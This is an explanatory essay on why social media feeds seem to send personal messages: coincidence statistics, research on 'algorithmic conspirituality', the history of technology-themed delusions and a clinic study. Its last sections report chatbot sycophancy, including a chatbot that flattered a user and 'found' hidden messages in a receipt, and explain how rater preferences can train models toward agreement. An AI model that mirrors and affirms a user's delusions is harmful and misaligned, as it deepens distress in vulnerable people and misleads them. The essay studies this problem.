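Other people's behaviour is probably the most important reason why a feed can match something a person has never typed. TikTok says it may recommend a video because the video did well with users who have similar interests. Suppose the woman has recently been watching old songs and videos about clearing out cupboards, mostly late in the evening. If other people with those habits often finish clips about lost friends, the system can offer her one too. It doesn't need any information about her friend or an explanation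 of why the habits go together. Thousands of people may get the same clip that night, and those who aren't missing anyone will swipe past it and forget it.

The thought and the clip can also have the same cause. Suppose a song from her school years came up on the app on Tuesday and she played it twice. The song could have started her thinking about her friend, and playing it twice could have made her history look more like that of viewers who like clips about the past. When the clip appears on Thursday while she is thinking about her friend, it seems like a response to her thought, though neither caused the other. The feed may even have prompted the thought. She could have half watched a video about a school reunion earlier in the week, forgotten it, and then wondered why the app seemed to know what she was thinking.

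Her contacts can also affect what she sees. On X, an original post can get a reply weight of 20 instead of 5 if its author and the user follow each other, so its score rises most when the model predicts that the user will reply. A service that has people's address books can find connections they never told it about, and it could show her a clip because several of her old classmates watched it this week. A service can also usually tell roughly where a phone is from its internet connection, so it might show her videos about friendship that people in her home town are watching because the local school is closing.

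She has no way to find out which of these possible routes, if any, brought her the clip. Even an engineer at the company might struggle to explain the recommendation to her in words, because the predictions come from a very large number of small influences.

Once she begins to wonder about messages, the way she watches can bring her more videos that seem like messages. She may pause on anything that could be a sign, replay it and read the comments to see whether other people got it too. All of this adds to her watch time, which does not show whether she paused from fear or delight. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that this pattern could be hard to break, although they did not test videos about signs. The most effective way to tell TikTok to stop showing a topic was to mark videos "Not Interested", an option they describe as buried in the interface. Once their accounts stopped signalling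 disinterest, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of the feeds again.

A person who says the signs are increasing may be right, because the feed can contain more of them than it did a month ago. The person's own attention is enough to explain the increase.

### The arithmetic of coincidence

Even a feed that used no data about its viewers would sometimes show them posts that matched their thoughts. A simple calculation illustrates how often this might happen, though nobody has measured the figures it uses.

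Suppose someone sees 200 short videos a day and has 50 passing thoughts a day distinct enough to recognise in a video. Any video could match any thought, so there are 200 × 50 = 10,000 pairs a day. If only one pair in a million is a match striking enough to tell a friend about, the person can expect 0.01 striking matches a day, or 3.65 a year. The chance of none in a year is about 2.6% (e⁻³·⁶⁵), so the chance of at least one is about 97%.

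A real feed is personalised, which makes matches more likely for the reasons above. If it makes them 20 times as likely, the expected number rises to 0.2 a day, or 6 in 30 days, and the chance of at least one in that time is 99.75%. The woman became more suspicious when something similar happened the following week. On these figures, the chance of at least one striking match in any given week is about 75%, compared with 7% for the unpersonalised feed.

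The result depends heavily on the guess of one in a million. If the true rate were ten times lower, someone with a personalised feed would have about a 45% chance of a striking match in a given month, but would still be almost certain to have one within a year. The calculation also treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't, because people think about the same thing for days and feeds show similar clips in runs. The expected number of matches stays the same, but they cluster, so there will be more months with few or no matches and more weeks with several. A worried person could take such a week as a sign that somebody had stepped up a campaign.

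Given enough opportunities, even an extremely unlikely event will probably happen. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller called this the law of truly large numbers in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989). One of their examples is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months. Newspapers put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is about right for a particular person who buys one ticket for each of two particular draws, but millions of people buy lottery tickets repeatedly. Two other statisticians calculated that someone in the United States was more likely than not to win twice within seven years.

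Feeds also have enormous numbers of users. If a million people had the habits in the example, they would see about 10,000 striking matches a day in total, even if their feeds weren't personalized. Only the people who saw a match would have anything to post about, and they might well do so.

Someone who uses a feed heavily should therefore expect to be startled by a match now and then. This arithmetic doesn't show what caused a particular match, which can only be determined from evidence.

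### Why matches seem rarer than they are

People usually judge how unlikely a coincidence is by the exact event that occurred. The woman asks how likely it was that a clip about writing to a lost friend would appear just as she thought of hers. But she would have been nearly as struck by a clip from the town where they grew up, a stranger with her friend's name, or the song they used to sing on the bus. The clip could also have appeared an hour later or the next morning. Like anyone, she didn't list these possibilities beforehand, so she considers only the one that occurred.

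Diaconis and Mosteller show that coincidences become much more likely when near misses count. In a group of 23 people, there is a slightly better than even chance that two share a birthday. If birthdays within a week of each other also count, seven people are enough for a similar chance. They also describe research by the psychologist Ruma Falk, who found that people are more surprised by a coincidence when it happens to them than when it happens to someone else. This may explain why friends often seem unimpressed by a story that made a strong impression on the teller.

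Another effect is the frequency illusion, which the linguist Arnold Zwicky named in 2005. Someone learns an unusual word, seems to come across it three times in the next few days, and concludes that it has suddenly become common. Usually the word was about as common before, but the person didn't notice it. Each new sighting then seems to confirm that something has changed.

On a feed, this effect is hard to separate from a real change. The woman notices clips about lost friends more than she used to, but the feed may also be showing her more of them because she watches them. The explanation that she is only noticing them more could therefore be wrong, and she may have good reason to reject it.

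People also forget the misses. In the example with a personalised feed, someone sees 6,000 videos in a month, and about six of them strikingly match a thought. The other 5,994 leave little trace, because nobody remembers thinking about a dentist's appointment and then seeing a cooking video. Nearly all of the 1,500 thoughts the person had that month also went unmatched. The six matches seem like a pattern when recalled on their own, but they would look much less impressive in a full record of the month.

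### Research on algorithmic conspirituality

Many people who notice such matches give them a spiritual meaning. Researchers call this algorithmic conspirituality, the belief that an algorithm knows people intimately and delivers meaningful messages to them at the right moment. *In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022), named after TikTok's main feed, the For You Page, introduced the term. The paper adapted it from "conspirituality", an older word for a blend of conspiracy theory and New Age belief in which nothing happens by accident and everything is connected.

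The researchers collected TikTok videos that had come up in their own feeds, narrowed them down to about ten, and examined three closely. In one, a woman says that the viewer once asked her to bring a reminder, and that this video is that reminder. She tells the viewer not to live in fear, because they are in a time of transition and have dormant talents. The top comment begins "The timing of this is immaculate." The commenter had stopped working about a month earlier and was worried about money.

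Cotter and colleagues compare the reminder to a horoscope, which helps explain the reaction. Most adults could call some part of their lives a transition, and few would deny having unused talents. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave each of his students what he said was a personal character sketch. They rated its accuracy at more than 4 out of 5 on average, although they had all received the same sketch, drawn largely from an astrology book. The commenter's worry about money was real, but she connected it to the video herself, since the video had not mentioned money.

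In another of the three videos, a woman says that she won't even add a hashtag and that anyone who sees the video was meant to see it. She then warns against miserable people who bring others down. One commenter had just received hurtful words from someone she used to look up to, and took the video as proof that TikTok had "heard it all". She seemed pleased rather than alarmed. Her comment draws on the belief that phones listen, which researchers have tested directly.

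TikTok can place a video without hashtags, although leaving them out suggests that the algorithm had no information and that some other power delivered it. TikTok also uses captions, music and the behaviour of the people who watch. Once a first batch of viewers has seen the video, the system can offer it to people similar to those who watched to the end.

The third video, about dating, recommends asking to see a new partner's For You Page because its creator believes the feed reflects the person's real values. The claim is about how closely the algorithm's recommendations match the user, and it doesn't imply that anyone is sending messages through the feed.

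Three videos that researchers chose from their own feeds can illustrate an idea without showing how common it is. Kanthawala, Cotter and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic conspirituality*, later analysed how TikTok videos express the belief and identified five dimensions: relational, injunctive, personal, spiritual and conspiratorial. Videos from the related studies suggest what these labels cover. A creator's promise always to be there for the viewer is relational. Calling the video a sign to take Instagram seriously is injunctive, because it tells the viewer to do something. The talk of dormant talents is personal, messages from God or a spirit are spiritual, and the remark that TikTok heard everything has a conspiratorial side.

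Kanthawala and colleagues argue that this kind of message could also persuade people to change their behaviour, for better or worse, in areas such as smoking and mental health.

Some users describe the feed in terms of an established religion. *How #ChristianTikTok Users Understand and Utilize the Platform's Algorithm*, an article by Allan from the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania, describes Sara Reinis and Corrina Laughlin's analysis of more than 500 videos by Christian TikTok users. Some of these users see a video's reach as a direct expression of God's will. One reported that God had told him "I am your algorithm". Others think the platform suppresses Christians, and some of them take poor reach as a sign that they are on the right track. A user who takes high reach as God's favour and low reach as the world's hostility can fit any result to the belief.

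### "If you see this, it's meant for you"

Everyone who sees the sentence "If you see this, it's meant for you" meets its condition, so it fits every viewer equally well, just as "Dear reader" fits anyone who opens the letter. Anyone it wasn't meant for would never see it, and so couldn't report that it was wrong.

The comments then make the message look more accurate than it is. Suppose 3 million people see a video telling them to let go of someone who has hurt them. If the message fits the recent life of one viewer in a hundred, it fits 30,000 people, and if one in a hundred of those people leaves a comment, the video gets 300 comments like "I needed to hear this". Most of the other 2,970,000 viewers swipe past without commenting. A new viewer who opens the comments finds hundreds of strangers saying the video reached them at the right time.

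The system did choose the video for that viewer, so the sentence is also partly true, which adds to its effect. But the writer did not know who would see the words, and the software delivered them without any message of its own.

Creators know that the wording works. In *Whoever needs to see it, will see it*, De, Cotter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who make such videos. They found them mainly by searching TikTok for phrases such as "This is a sign". One creator had heard a pastor address more than 10,000 people and noticed that he always said "you", never "y'all". She explained that listeners who hear "y'all" can decide the speaker must mean somebody else.

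Another creator discovered the phrase in a video that claimed to be a message for the viewer about a breakup. He wasn't going through one, but he realised that he had watched to the end. He began to use the phrase himself, and his impression was that his videos never did as well without it, though he may have put more effort into the ones that had it. Still, his story shows how the phrase can keep people watching even when the message doesn't fit them, which adds to the watch time that the system records.

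Several of these creators seem sincere, and told De and colleagues that they felt God or a spirit working through them. Before posting, one man prays that the Lord will show the video only to those who are supposed to see it. Another feels that his twin brother, who died three years before the interview, is speaking through his messages. One woman left out everything that might help her video spread, as a test of faith. She was content for the algorithm to deliver it, but thought it would be "even better" if God did.

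Other uses are commercial. One of the 14 creators called her video a sign to visit an island in Michigan, and another told women it was their sign to train their back muscles. Cotter and colleagues reproduce a similar sponsored post for a shop's prize draw.

### Knowing how the feed works and believing anyway

Belief in such messages doesn't seem to disappear once people learn that software chooses the videos. For *If you're reading this, it's meant for you* (2024), Cotter, Ritchart and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 25 TikTok users. They describe an attitude they call reflexive ambivalence, in which people examine their own reactions and try to separate a logical view of the algorithm from a mystical one.

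Kelley Cotter said in Penn State News' *Q&A* that everyone the team had interviewed understood, at least to some degree, that the feed was a technology for personalising videos. Those who leaned towards a divine explanation tended to describe a video that fitted them extraordinarily well, a time of strong emotion, or spiritual beliefs they already held. Some saw the algorithm as a channel for a higher power. Someone who believes this can accept a full account of how the software ranks videos and still hold that God arranged the outcome.

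The interviewees generally did not want to believe it, and one called the idea "goofy". But some had at times drawn hope from a well-timed video, or felt affirmed by one when they needed it, and at those moments they did seem to want to believe. Cotter compares this to horoscopes and chain letters, which most people say they don't believe in but sometimes can't entirely dismiss. The study had only 25 participants, so it can't show how common these attitudes are.

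For many people, then, the experience is comforting or playful, and it usually comes with some doubt, which makes it more like an idea of reference than a delusion. Most of the users and creators in these studies attribute the messages to God, a spirit, the universe or simply a very perceptive algorithm, and they feel gratitude more often than fear. Unlike people who believe in a hidden superintelligence, they don't generally claim that someone has built a secret AI.

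The comfort can matter a great deal. One creator told De and colleagues about a letter from a woman who had planned to end her life and had already written to her family. That night, one of his videos came up while she was scrolling through TikTok. She watched all of his messages and, by her account, stayed alive because of them. Given how many people see these videos, it may be quite ordinary for a ranking system to show one to someone in despair, but that doesn't make the help she received less important.

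Others came to depend on the messages. Creators described viewers who called them in the middle of the night in great distress, asked them for blessings or treated them as prophets. Some became abusive when a reply took two weeks. One young woman gave advice on "manifesting", the idea that wishing for something in the right way makes it happen. A viewer told her they would die if a certain person did not text them back. She told the viewer to love themselves more than they loved somebody else, and then began to feel guilty.

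## How a suspicion about technology becomes a fixed belief

Most people who feel that a feed has a message for them are amused, moved or briefly uneasy, and never become ill. In a few, doubt disappears and the impression grows into a technology delusion, a delusion involving devices, networks, platforms or AI. Doctors mostly see such beliefs in people with psychosis, who have lost touch with reality and may, for example, hold delusions or hear voices that nobody else hears. Over two centuries, these beliefs have changed much less than the machines they involve.

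### The air loom and the influencing machine

In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem hospital, published a book about the delusions of one patient, James Tilly Matthews. Matthews believed that a gang in a nearby cellar was tormenting him with an "Air Loom", which wove gases into a magnetic fluid and aimed it at him. He thought the gang forced thoughts into his head and squeezed the air around his chest until he couldn't breathe. Jay's *Illustrations of Madness James Tilly Matthews and the Air Loom* (2014) describes how the machine combined mesmerism with the advanced science of the day, such as the electric battery and the chemistry of gases. Matthews also believed that similar gangs across London controlled the mind of the prime minister, William Pitt.

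Much of this could come from a forum post written this year if "magnetic fluid" were replaced with "data". The story describes a concealed machine that works at a distance, steers a whole country and also targets one man personally.

Matthews had a real political history. During the French Revolution he carried peace proposals between London and Paris and met Pitt several times. The French then arrested him as a suspected spy and held him for three years, during which he constantly feared the guillotine. He came home convinced that the government had betrayed him, and he was committed to Bethlem after shouting an accusation of treason at a minister in the House of Commons. Haslam treated his stories of espionage as one more symptom. In 1809 two physicians examined Matthews for his family and judged him sane, partly because they reasoned that a sane man locked up unjustly would also be hostile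 to authority. The hospital kept him anyway, on the Home Secretary's recommendation.

The air loom was not real, but Haslam was wrong to assume that a man with one impossible belief had nothing true to report. It is easy to make the same mistake with a relative who is frightened of their phone.

A century later in Vienna, the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who complained of a machine made of boxes, cranks, wires and batteries (*The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia*, 1919). They said it showed them pictures, put thoughts into their heads or drained them away, and caused sensations they couldn't describe. They believed enemies operated it, most often doctors who had treated them. The patients used all their technical knowledge to explain the machine, but felt that no known invention could fully explain its powers.

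Tausk thought that belief in the machine came last. At first a person's thoughts, face or limbs simply feel strange. Some people stop there, while others conclude that someone is causing the change by suggestion or telepathy, and some of them later come to believe that this someone uses a machine. Tausk attributed this to "the need for causality that is inherent in man". On his account, the person has noticed a real change but is mistaken about its source. He admitted that he had not seen any single patient go through the whole sequence and had assembled it from people at different stages. Still, most modern theories retain the idea that a delusion begins as an explanation for a strange experience.

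### From radio to reality television

Hospital records give some idea of how new technology enters delusions. Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008) examined 120 years of patient records in *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*. They picked ten records at random from each decade, according to Mind Hacks' *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008), and found that delusions of outside control with technical themes increased significantly after radio and television spread through Slovenia. The size of the change is uncertain because the sample is small and doctors in the 1890s probably wrote down different things from doctors in the 1990s.

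Politics and disease enter delusions too. Burns, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *‘The algorithm is hacked’*, cite a study of an American hospital whose patients had delusions about syphilis in the early 1900s, Germans during the Second World War and Communists during the Cold War. Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity, meaning that the form of a delusion stays much the same while its content changes with the times. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review of 43 sources, accept the idea but point out that anyone can read a new technological theme as confirming it. A stricter test would predict in advance which themes will appear with which technologies, which the researchers they reviewed had not tried.

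A 1997 case report described a man who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. Some later patients with internet delusions had never used the internet or a computer. Apparently, a person needs only to have heard of a technology to form a delusion about it. This matters for superintelligence because nearly everyone has heard of the idea, though nobody is publicly known to have encountered one.

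In the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, a man discovers that his whole life is a television programme. Joel Gold, a psychiatrist, and his brother Ian, a philosopher, later described patients who believed much the same about their own lives. *The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012) presents these patients, who explicitly mentioned the film. Bokhari and colleagues count five cases in the paper.

To explain such beliefs, the Golds proposed that the mind has a "suspicion system", which helps people work out when others mean them harm. Everybody needs such a system because other people sometimes do mean harm. Technology and Society's review of the brothers' book tells of a man whose colleagues agreed that he was paranoid and then plotted to get rid of him. In the Golds' view, paranoia is suspicion that can't be switched off. Pacific Standard's *The Truman Show Delusion* contrasts this with a theory from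 the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart and his colleagues, in which delusional patients have had strange experiences and can't reason properly about them.

The Golds' theory has the advantage of explaining why delusions are so often about people. According to the review, the brothers sorted delusions into 12 types and thought that every type involved people, which goes a little too far. *Who Are People with Psychosis Delusional about?* (Pappa, Raihani and Bell, 2025) examined the records of 205 patients in south London. About five in six records mentioned a particular person or other being, but 34 described only delusions with no social content. The theory also assumes that a suspicion system exists, and a theorist can stretch that system to cover almost any fear of other people.

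Pappa and colleagues found that family members made up 31% of the individuals in these delusions, acquaintances 17%, religious figures 13%, and famous, royal and other cultural figures 11%. They excluded organisations such as the CIA and had no category for an AI, so the figures don't show how common it is to suspect either. The figures do suggest that it is very common for a relative, such as a mother or husband, to be accused. One of Burns and colleagues' patients thought her mother was tapping her phone.

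In most of the older cases, the believer thinks that people control the machine, whether a gang, a doctor or a neighbour. Someone who believes that a superintelligence is addressing them attributes the intentions to the machine itself rather than to a human operator. Bokhari and colleagues leave open whether new technology changes only the vocabulary of delusions or also the experience.

### One man's suspicion, step by step

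Martin is an invented example. He is 27, has moved to a new city for a warehouse job, and knows nobody there. He has just argued with his manager. One night his router restarts twice, and ten minutes later his feed shows a clip about employers who spy on their staff.

The aberrant salience hypothesis offers one reason why Martin might now think about a router he would ignore on most nights. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, helps to mark which events deserve attention. If that signalling goes wrong, neutral events can feel significant, and the person looks for a reason. The router's blinking light, the timing of the clip and a van outside would all seem to mean something before Martin had any idea what they meant. The standard drugs for psychosis block dopamine and often reduce delusions, which gives the theory some support.

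The hypothesis explains the feeling better than the conclusion. Dopamine doesn't explain why the conclusion involves Martin's employer, and if any neutral event can take on meaning, it is hard to see why delusions are so often about close relatives. The hypothesis is also harder to apply to feeds, because a clip in a feed isn't quite a neutral event. Software selected it as something Martin was likely to watch, so some of its pull would work on anybody.

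Martin decides that evening that his employer is probably watching him through the router. Psychologists call making a quick decision on little evidence "jumping to conclusions", and they usually measure it with a task that uses two jars of beads. In the standard version, one jar holds 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one of the jars, which is hidden, and the participant can see as many beads as they like before saying which jar it is. Researchers generally count a decision after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions. On average, people with delusions ask for fewer beads than other people.

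If the jars are equally likely at the start, a single red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% likely. A second red bead raises this to 97%, which is 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), and a third to 99.5%. A person who stops after two red beads therefore has strong evidence for their choice, and it seems harsh to call this a bias. Some participants may also stop early because they are bored or have misunderstood the instructions. Stopping early is common among people without delusions too, and many people with delusions ask for more beads.

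The task also differs from Martin's situation because its instructions describe both jars, while he has thought of only one explanation. If he had considered that providers update routers at night, he might have noticed that two restarts and a clip about work were about as likely whether or not anyone was watching him, and so gave him little reason to think someone was.

The psychologist Daniel Freeman gives the most detailed account of what happens next. In his model, a persecutory delusion is a belief about a threat. Someone has an odd or upsetting experience, looks for an explanation and decides they are in danger, especially if they already see themselves as vulnerable and others as hostile. Other children bullied Martin at school, and he half expects people to turn on him, so he easily comes to think that his manager wants him gone.

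Worry then keeps the thought going. Martin lies awake asking what they have recorded and who has seen it, and each question makes him think of a new, less likely threat. The evidence for the role of worry is better than for most parts of the model. Bokhari and colleagues cite research in which therapy that reduced worry also reduced persecutory delusions, so worry is probably a cause of the delusions and not just a result.

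By now Martin is sleeping about four hours a night. Poor sleep and paranoia tend to go together, and each can plausibly worsen the other, though most people who sleep badly do not develop delusions. Freeman led a large trial with British students, published in 2017, in which an online treatment for insomnia also slightly reduced paranoid thoughts.

Martin also has nobody to tell. A flatmate might have mentioned that her connection had dropped that night too. Bokhari and colleagues describe an Israeli report on three people whose psychosis involved the internet. They had no psychiatric history, but they were lonely or had recently lost someone, and had little experience with technology. Three cases can't establish a cause, and a delusion can also cause isolation, because frightened people withdraw.

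Martin eventually unplugs the router, stops using his phone at home and avoids the canteen. When nothing bad happens, he concludes that his precautions are working. If he had kept the router on, nothing bad would have happened either, and he might have learned that he didn't need to unplug it. Psychologists call these precautions safety behaviours, and they can keep people from discovering evidence against their fears. One patient described by Burns and colleagues refused to use his mobile phone at home because he thought his upstairs neighbours were tampering with his WiFi. Another "tore apart his home and got rid of all electronics".

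The same precautions can be sensible. A woman whose former partner once tracked her phone has good reason to change her settings, and nobody can tell from the precautions alone whether a person has such a reason. It is also hard to show that avoidance strengthens a belief, since people with stronger beliefs already avoid more.

A weakness of Freeman's model is that nearly every case will fit it somehow, because it includes anxiety, low mood, reasoning, life events, drugs and odd experiences. It is also a model of threat, so it is less useful for explaining why someone believes that a kindly AI is guiding them.

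After six weeks, Martin has gone from suspecting that his employer is watching him to being certain of it. When his sister suggests a software update, he wonders who told her to. At nearly every point, a few good nights' sleep or a chat with a neighbour might have been enough for him to see the router as just an annoyance again.

### Technology delusions at a Los Angeles clinic

The largest recent study of real cases comes from a day programme for psychotic disorders at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Burns and colleagues read the treatment notes of 228 adults who attended between December 2016 and May 2024. The patients' average age was 29, and 94% had been in a psychiatric hospital at least once. The notes described delusions in 201 patients, of whom 104 (51.7%) mentioned the internet or other new technology.

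The most common belief, which 40 patients held, was that someone had hacked their computer, phone or WiFi. Another 21 described hidden cameras, microphones or similar devices, and 11 had a version of the Truman Show delusion. About a quarter of the patients with technology delusions mentioned social media. One man believed he was receiving "special messages in his Spotify playlists". A woman thought people on Instagram were mocking her, and another patient thought Instagram was "responding to her thoughts in real time". Someone else reported YouTube messages that would "pop up with my exact thought".

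Those last reports are close to what the woman in the kitchen felt when the clip about lost friends appeared, and to what some contented TikTok users say, so the wording of a belief can't be used to tell whether the person is ill. Burns and colleagues make a similar point about patients who feared that the government was monitoring their political posts or that apps were reaching into other parts of their phones. They regarded such fears as delusional only because of the context, the distress and how much the patients had made the fears about themselves.

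Ordinary faults and updates started some of the fears. One patient became frightened when her Twitter app changed its name to X, and another grew suspicious after seeing that his router had reset twice.

The researchers also found that the odds of a technology delusion rose by about 15% with each later year of admission. Odds differ from probability, so if half the patients had such delusions one year, this rise would bring the next year's share to about 53%. Over eight years the odds would roughly triple, but the study's margin of error allows anything from a very small rise to more than an eightfold one. Staff may also have asked about technology more often as they became aware of it, which would increase the number of delusions recorded in the notes even if patients had not changed.

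The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The text reports 104 people with technology delusions, but the table of patient characteristics lists 77 with them and 154 without, which adds up to 231 people instead of 228. If 77 is correct, the share among patients with delusions is about 38%, not 52%. The paper doesn't explain the difference or make clear which count produced the yearly trend. So it is safer to conclude that technology delusions were common at this clinic than that more than half of patients with delusions had them.

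The patients all had stable housing, weren't using drugs or alcohol, and were well enough for group therapy, so they may not resemble other people with psychosis. They also don't resemble feed users in general, because they were already ill when the study started. The study therefore can't show how many healthy people would become ill after noticing a strange recommendation.

### Five kinds of technology delusion

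Bokhari and colleagues sort the published cases into five overlapping categories, shown here with examples of each.

| Category | What the person believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and hacking | Someone is monitoring them through their own devices | Spyware in the phone is recording conversations |
| Implant and control | A device in the body reads or controls their mind | Surgeons left a tracking chip behind |
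| Broadcast and referential | Their life is a show for an audience | Everyone around them is an actor |
| Social media | Posts or features carry messages for them | A playlist contains a code |
| Algorithms and AI | An algorithm or AI monitors or directs them | An AI is arranging the events of their life |

Belief in a hidden superintelligence belongs mainly in the last category, but someone who thinks it speaks through Instagram and listens through the phone fits three categories. The review presents its list as a descriptive aid, and nobody has validated it for classifying patients. The evidence on algorithms and AI is the newest and most limited. It includes early work on chatbots, which raise separate problems because they reply to the user.

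Some psychiatrists suspect that technology itself encourages such beliefs, as well as supplying new words for old fears. In 2010 the German researchers Hirjak and Fuchs described three patients who believed that technical devices controlled them, and identified four features of modern technology that suit such beliefs. Its workings are hidden, so people can't look inside to rule out a suspicion. It works across long distances, which makes it seem plausible that a stranger on another continent could act on someone in their bedroom. It easily produces convincing sights and sounds of things that aren't there. The fourth, which they called the reification of mental processes, is that technology represents thoughts and feelings as things a machine can store, send or change.

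A recommendation feed clearly has the first two features, and its guesses about mood and interest come close to the fourth. Someone who already feels that their thoughts are not quite private can attach that feeling to a service that seems to hold a copy of their interests. This interpretation rests on only three cases, though, and Matthews built a very complete delusion around gas and magnets, without any such service.

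### Fear of technology in people who are not ill

Suspicion is common outside clinics. Mason, Stevenson and Freedman (2014), in *Ever-present threats from information technology*, cite estimates that 15% to 20% of people regularly have paranoid thoughts. In one English survey, 18.6% had felt in the previous year that people were against them, while 1.8% had suspected a plot to cause them serious harm. Bokhari and colleagues cite a study of 1,202 people without a psychiatric diagnosis, in which paranoid thoughts ranged smoothly from mild to severe, with no separate group of paranoid people. This smooth range makes an occasional strange thought look fairly normal, but it doesn't prove that mild and severe suspicion have the same causes.

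Mason and colleagues wanted to know whether fear of technology is just general paranoia with a new subject. They wrote a questionnaire, the Cyber-Paranoia and Fear Scale, and gave it to 181 people, 50 of whom worked in information technology. One part measures cyber-fear through fairly realistic worries, such as whether the authorities can track people through their travel cards. The other part measures cyber-paranoia through less realistic worries, such as strangers editing one's Facebook page.

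Among the 131 people outside the industry, cyber-paranoia had almost no correlation with general paranoia (0.01). It was higher in people who knew less about technology (−0.34) and had used the internet for fewer years (−0.41). Among the professionals, cyber-paranoia was correlated with general paranoia (0.59). The professionals also scored slightly higher than everyone else on cyber-fear. Knowing how the systems work evidently doesn't remove realistic worries, and may add some.

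The near-zero correlation partly reflects the questions. The cyber-paranoia items include computers harming children's brains and terrorists using the internet, and a person can agree with both without feeling that anyone is after them. The sample was also young and comfortable with computers, and the 2014 scale has no questions about recommendations or AI. Lack of knowledge may lead some people to misread an ordinary glitch, as several of the UCLA patients did, but education made no difference to which patients there had technology delusions.

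No study seems to have followed people from their first uncanny recommendation to see who became ill. But if the estimated rate of coincidences is even roughly right, nearly every heavy user of a feed gets such a recommendation within a year. Psychotic disorders are far less common than that, so an uncanny recommendation can't be enough to cause one by itself. Bokhari and colleagues advise clinicians to pay less attention to how odd a belief sounds than to how firmly the person holds it, how much of their time it takes up, and whether it distresses them or disrupts their life.

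### Communities that collect evidence of group stalking

Martin had nobody to talk to, but today he could find thousands of people online who would believe him. Some people believe in group stalking, or "gangstalking", in which a large network of strangers secretly follows and harasses them, often with the help of technology. They film what they take to be proof and post it. Bokhari and colleagues describe an analysis of such YouTube videos by Lustig and colleagues, and interpret them as showing that documenting the belief strengthens it.

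Suppose Martin films the van outside his flat. Because he is watching the street, he notices other vans. He posts the video, and people who have also filmed vans tell him he is right. That encourages him to film more. He also watches their videos, so his feed shows him more of them. Soon he has hours of footage and has found dozens of people who say they have seen the same thing.

The witnesses add little evidence, because each started with the same theory and went looking for examples. Forty videos of parked vans would exist whether or not anyone was following the people who filmed them. The collection also leaves out the vehicles that seemed unimportant.

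These communities blur the line between conspiracy theories and delusions, because members share a theory but each believes they are personally the target. Nobody knows how many members are ill, since the researchers had no diagnoses for the people in the videos. Some may be victims of stalking by one person, which deserves a proper investigation. For others, the group may be the only place where anyone takes their fear seriously, so if they begin to doubt the theory, they risk losing the people who believed them.

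## How chatbots can strengthen the belief

The people who swap videos of parked vans have to wait for one another to reply, but a chatbot replies within seconds at any hour. Unlike a feed, it also responds to what someone has just typed. The clip about lost friends only seemed to answer the woman in the kitchen, since its creator had made it before she had the thought. If she asks a chatbot "Was that video meant for me?", it answers her question, and the answer may be yes.

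An AI-associated delusion is a delusion that formed or grew during heavy chatbot use. The popular name is "AI psychosis", although many of the people it describes have never had a psychiatric assessment. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in 2023, before any cases were published, that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes a way this could happen, called the amplification spiral, a name that comes from people who have been through it.

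### The amplification spiral, step by step

Suppose Martin, the warehouse worker with the restarting router, asks a chatbot about the router before unplugging it. He writes that "they" are "watching" him through it. The chatbot uses the same words in its reply, discussing how "they" might be "watching". This mirroring of a user's vocabulary and sentence structure is called linguistic alignment.

The reply then brings in things he mentioned earlier, such as the argument with his manager and the van outside, and suggests how they might fit together. Augustin and colleagues call this hyperpersonalized generation, content built from one user's own history and ideas. Finally, the chatbot tells him he is right to be suspicious. This is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Martin sounds a little more certain in his next message and adds more details, and the process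 starts again from there.

In one of the studies that Augustin and colleagues review, 16 language models continued existing dialogues and mirrored their partners' sentence length and choice of small words. In another, which examined 1,319 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the chatbot adapted mostly to the user's first message, while users moved gradually towards the chatbot's style. An irrelevant word in a prompt can also affect the answer. When researchers asked GPT-4o to complete a sentence about the job of a man who likes yellow, it made him a school bus driver. However, nobody has shown that more mirroring makes a delusion more likely.

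The evidence for personal content comes mostly from individual cases. One man asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese restaurant receipt for hidden messages. The chatbot praised his eye for detail and said it had found references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A friend might have humoured him once and then changed the subject, but a chatbot doesn't get tired or bored. Another man, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot.

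Sycophancy is the best studied of the three and possibly the most important. Early experiments suggest that agreeable replies make people more certain of what they already believe. Chatbots also seem to agree more when users state a belief confidently and in the first person, so they may be least likely to challenge the users who most need a second opinion. In a simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, an agreeable chatbot and a paranoid user made each other's statements increasingly extreme. This shows that such a feedback loop is possible, though a simulated user does only what its designers specify.

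The spiral as a whole is still a hypothesis, as Augustin and colleagues say. Each of its three parts has some support, but nobody has shown that they combine to produce delusions, and no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

### Why training favours agreement

After training a language model on a huge amount of text, companies usually train it further using raters' choices between pairs of answers. They train a second model to predict these choices as a score, then train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it is pleasant to read, or because they can't tell that it is wrong.

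Even a mild preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 times out of 100. In the usual mathematical model, that answer's score is higher than the other's by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.4 ÷ β), where β sets how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behavior. If β is 0.1, the odds rise more than fiftyfold, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree about 98% of the time.

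The numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated because companies can also reward accuracy and penalise flattery. They don't always get the balance right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT agree with users even when their statements were deeply flawed, as *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* recounts.

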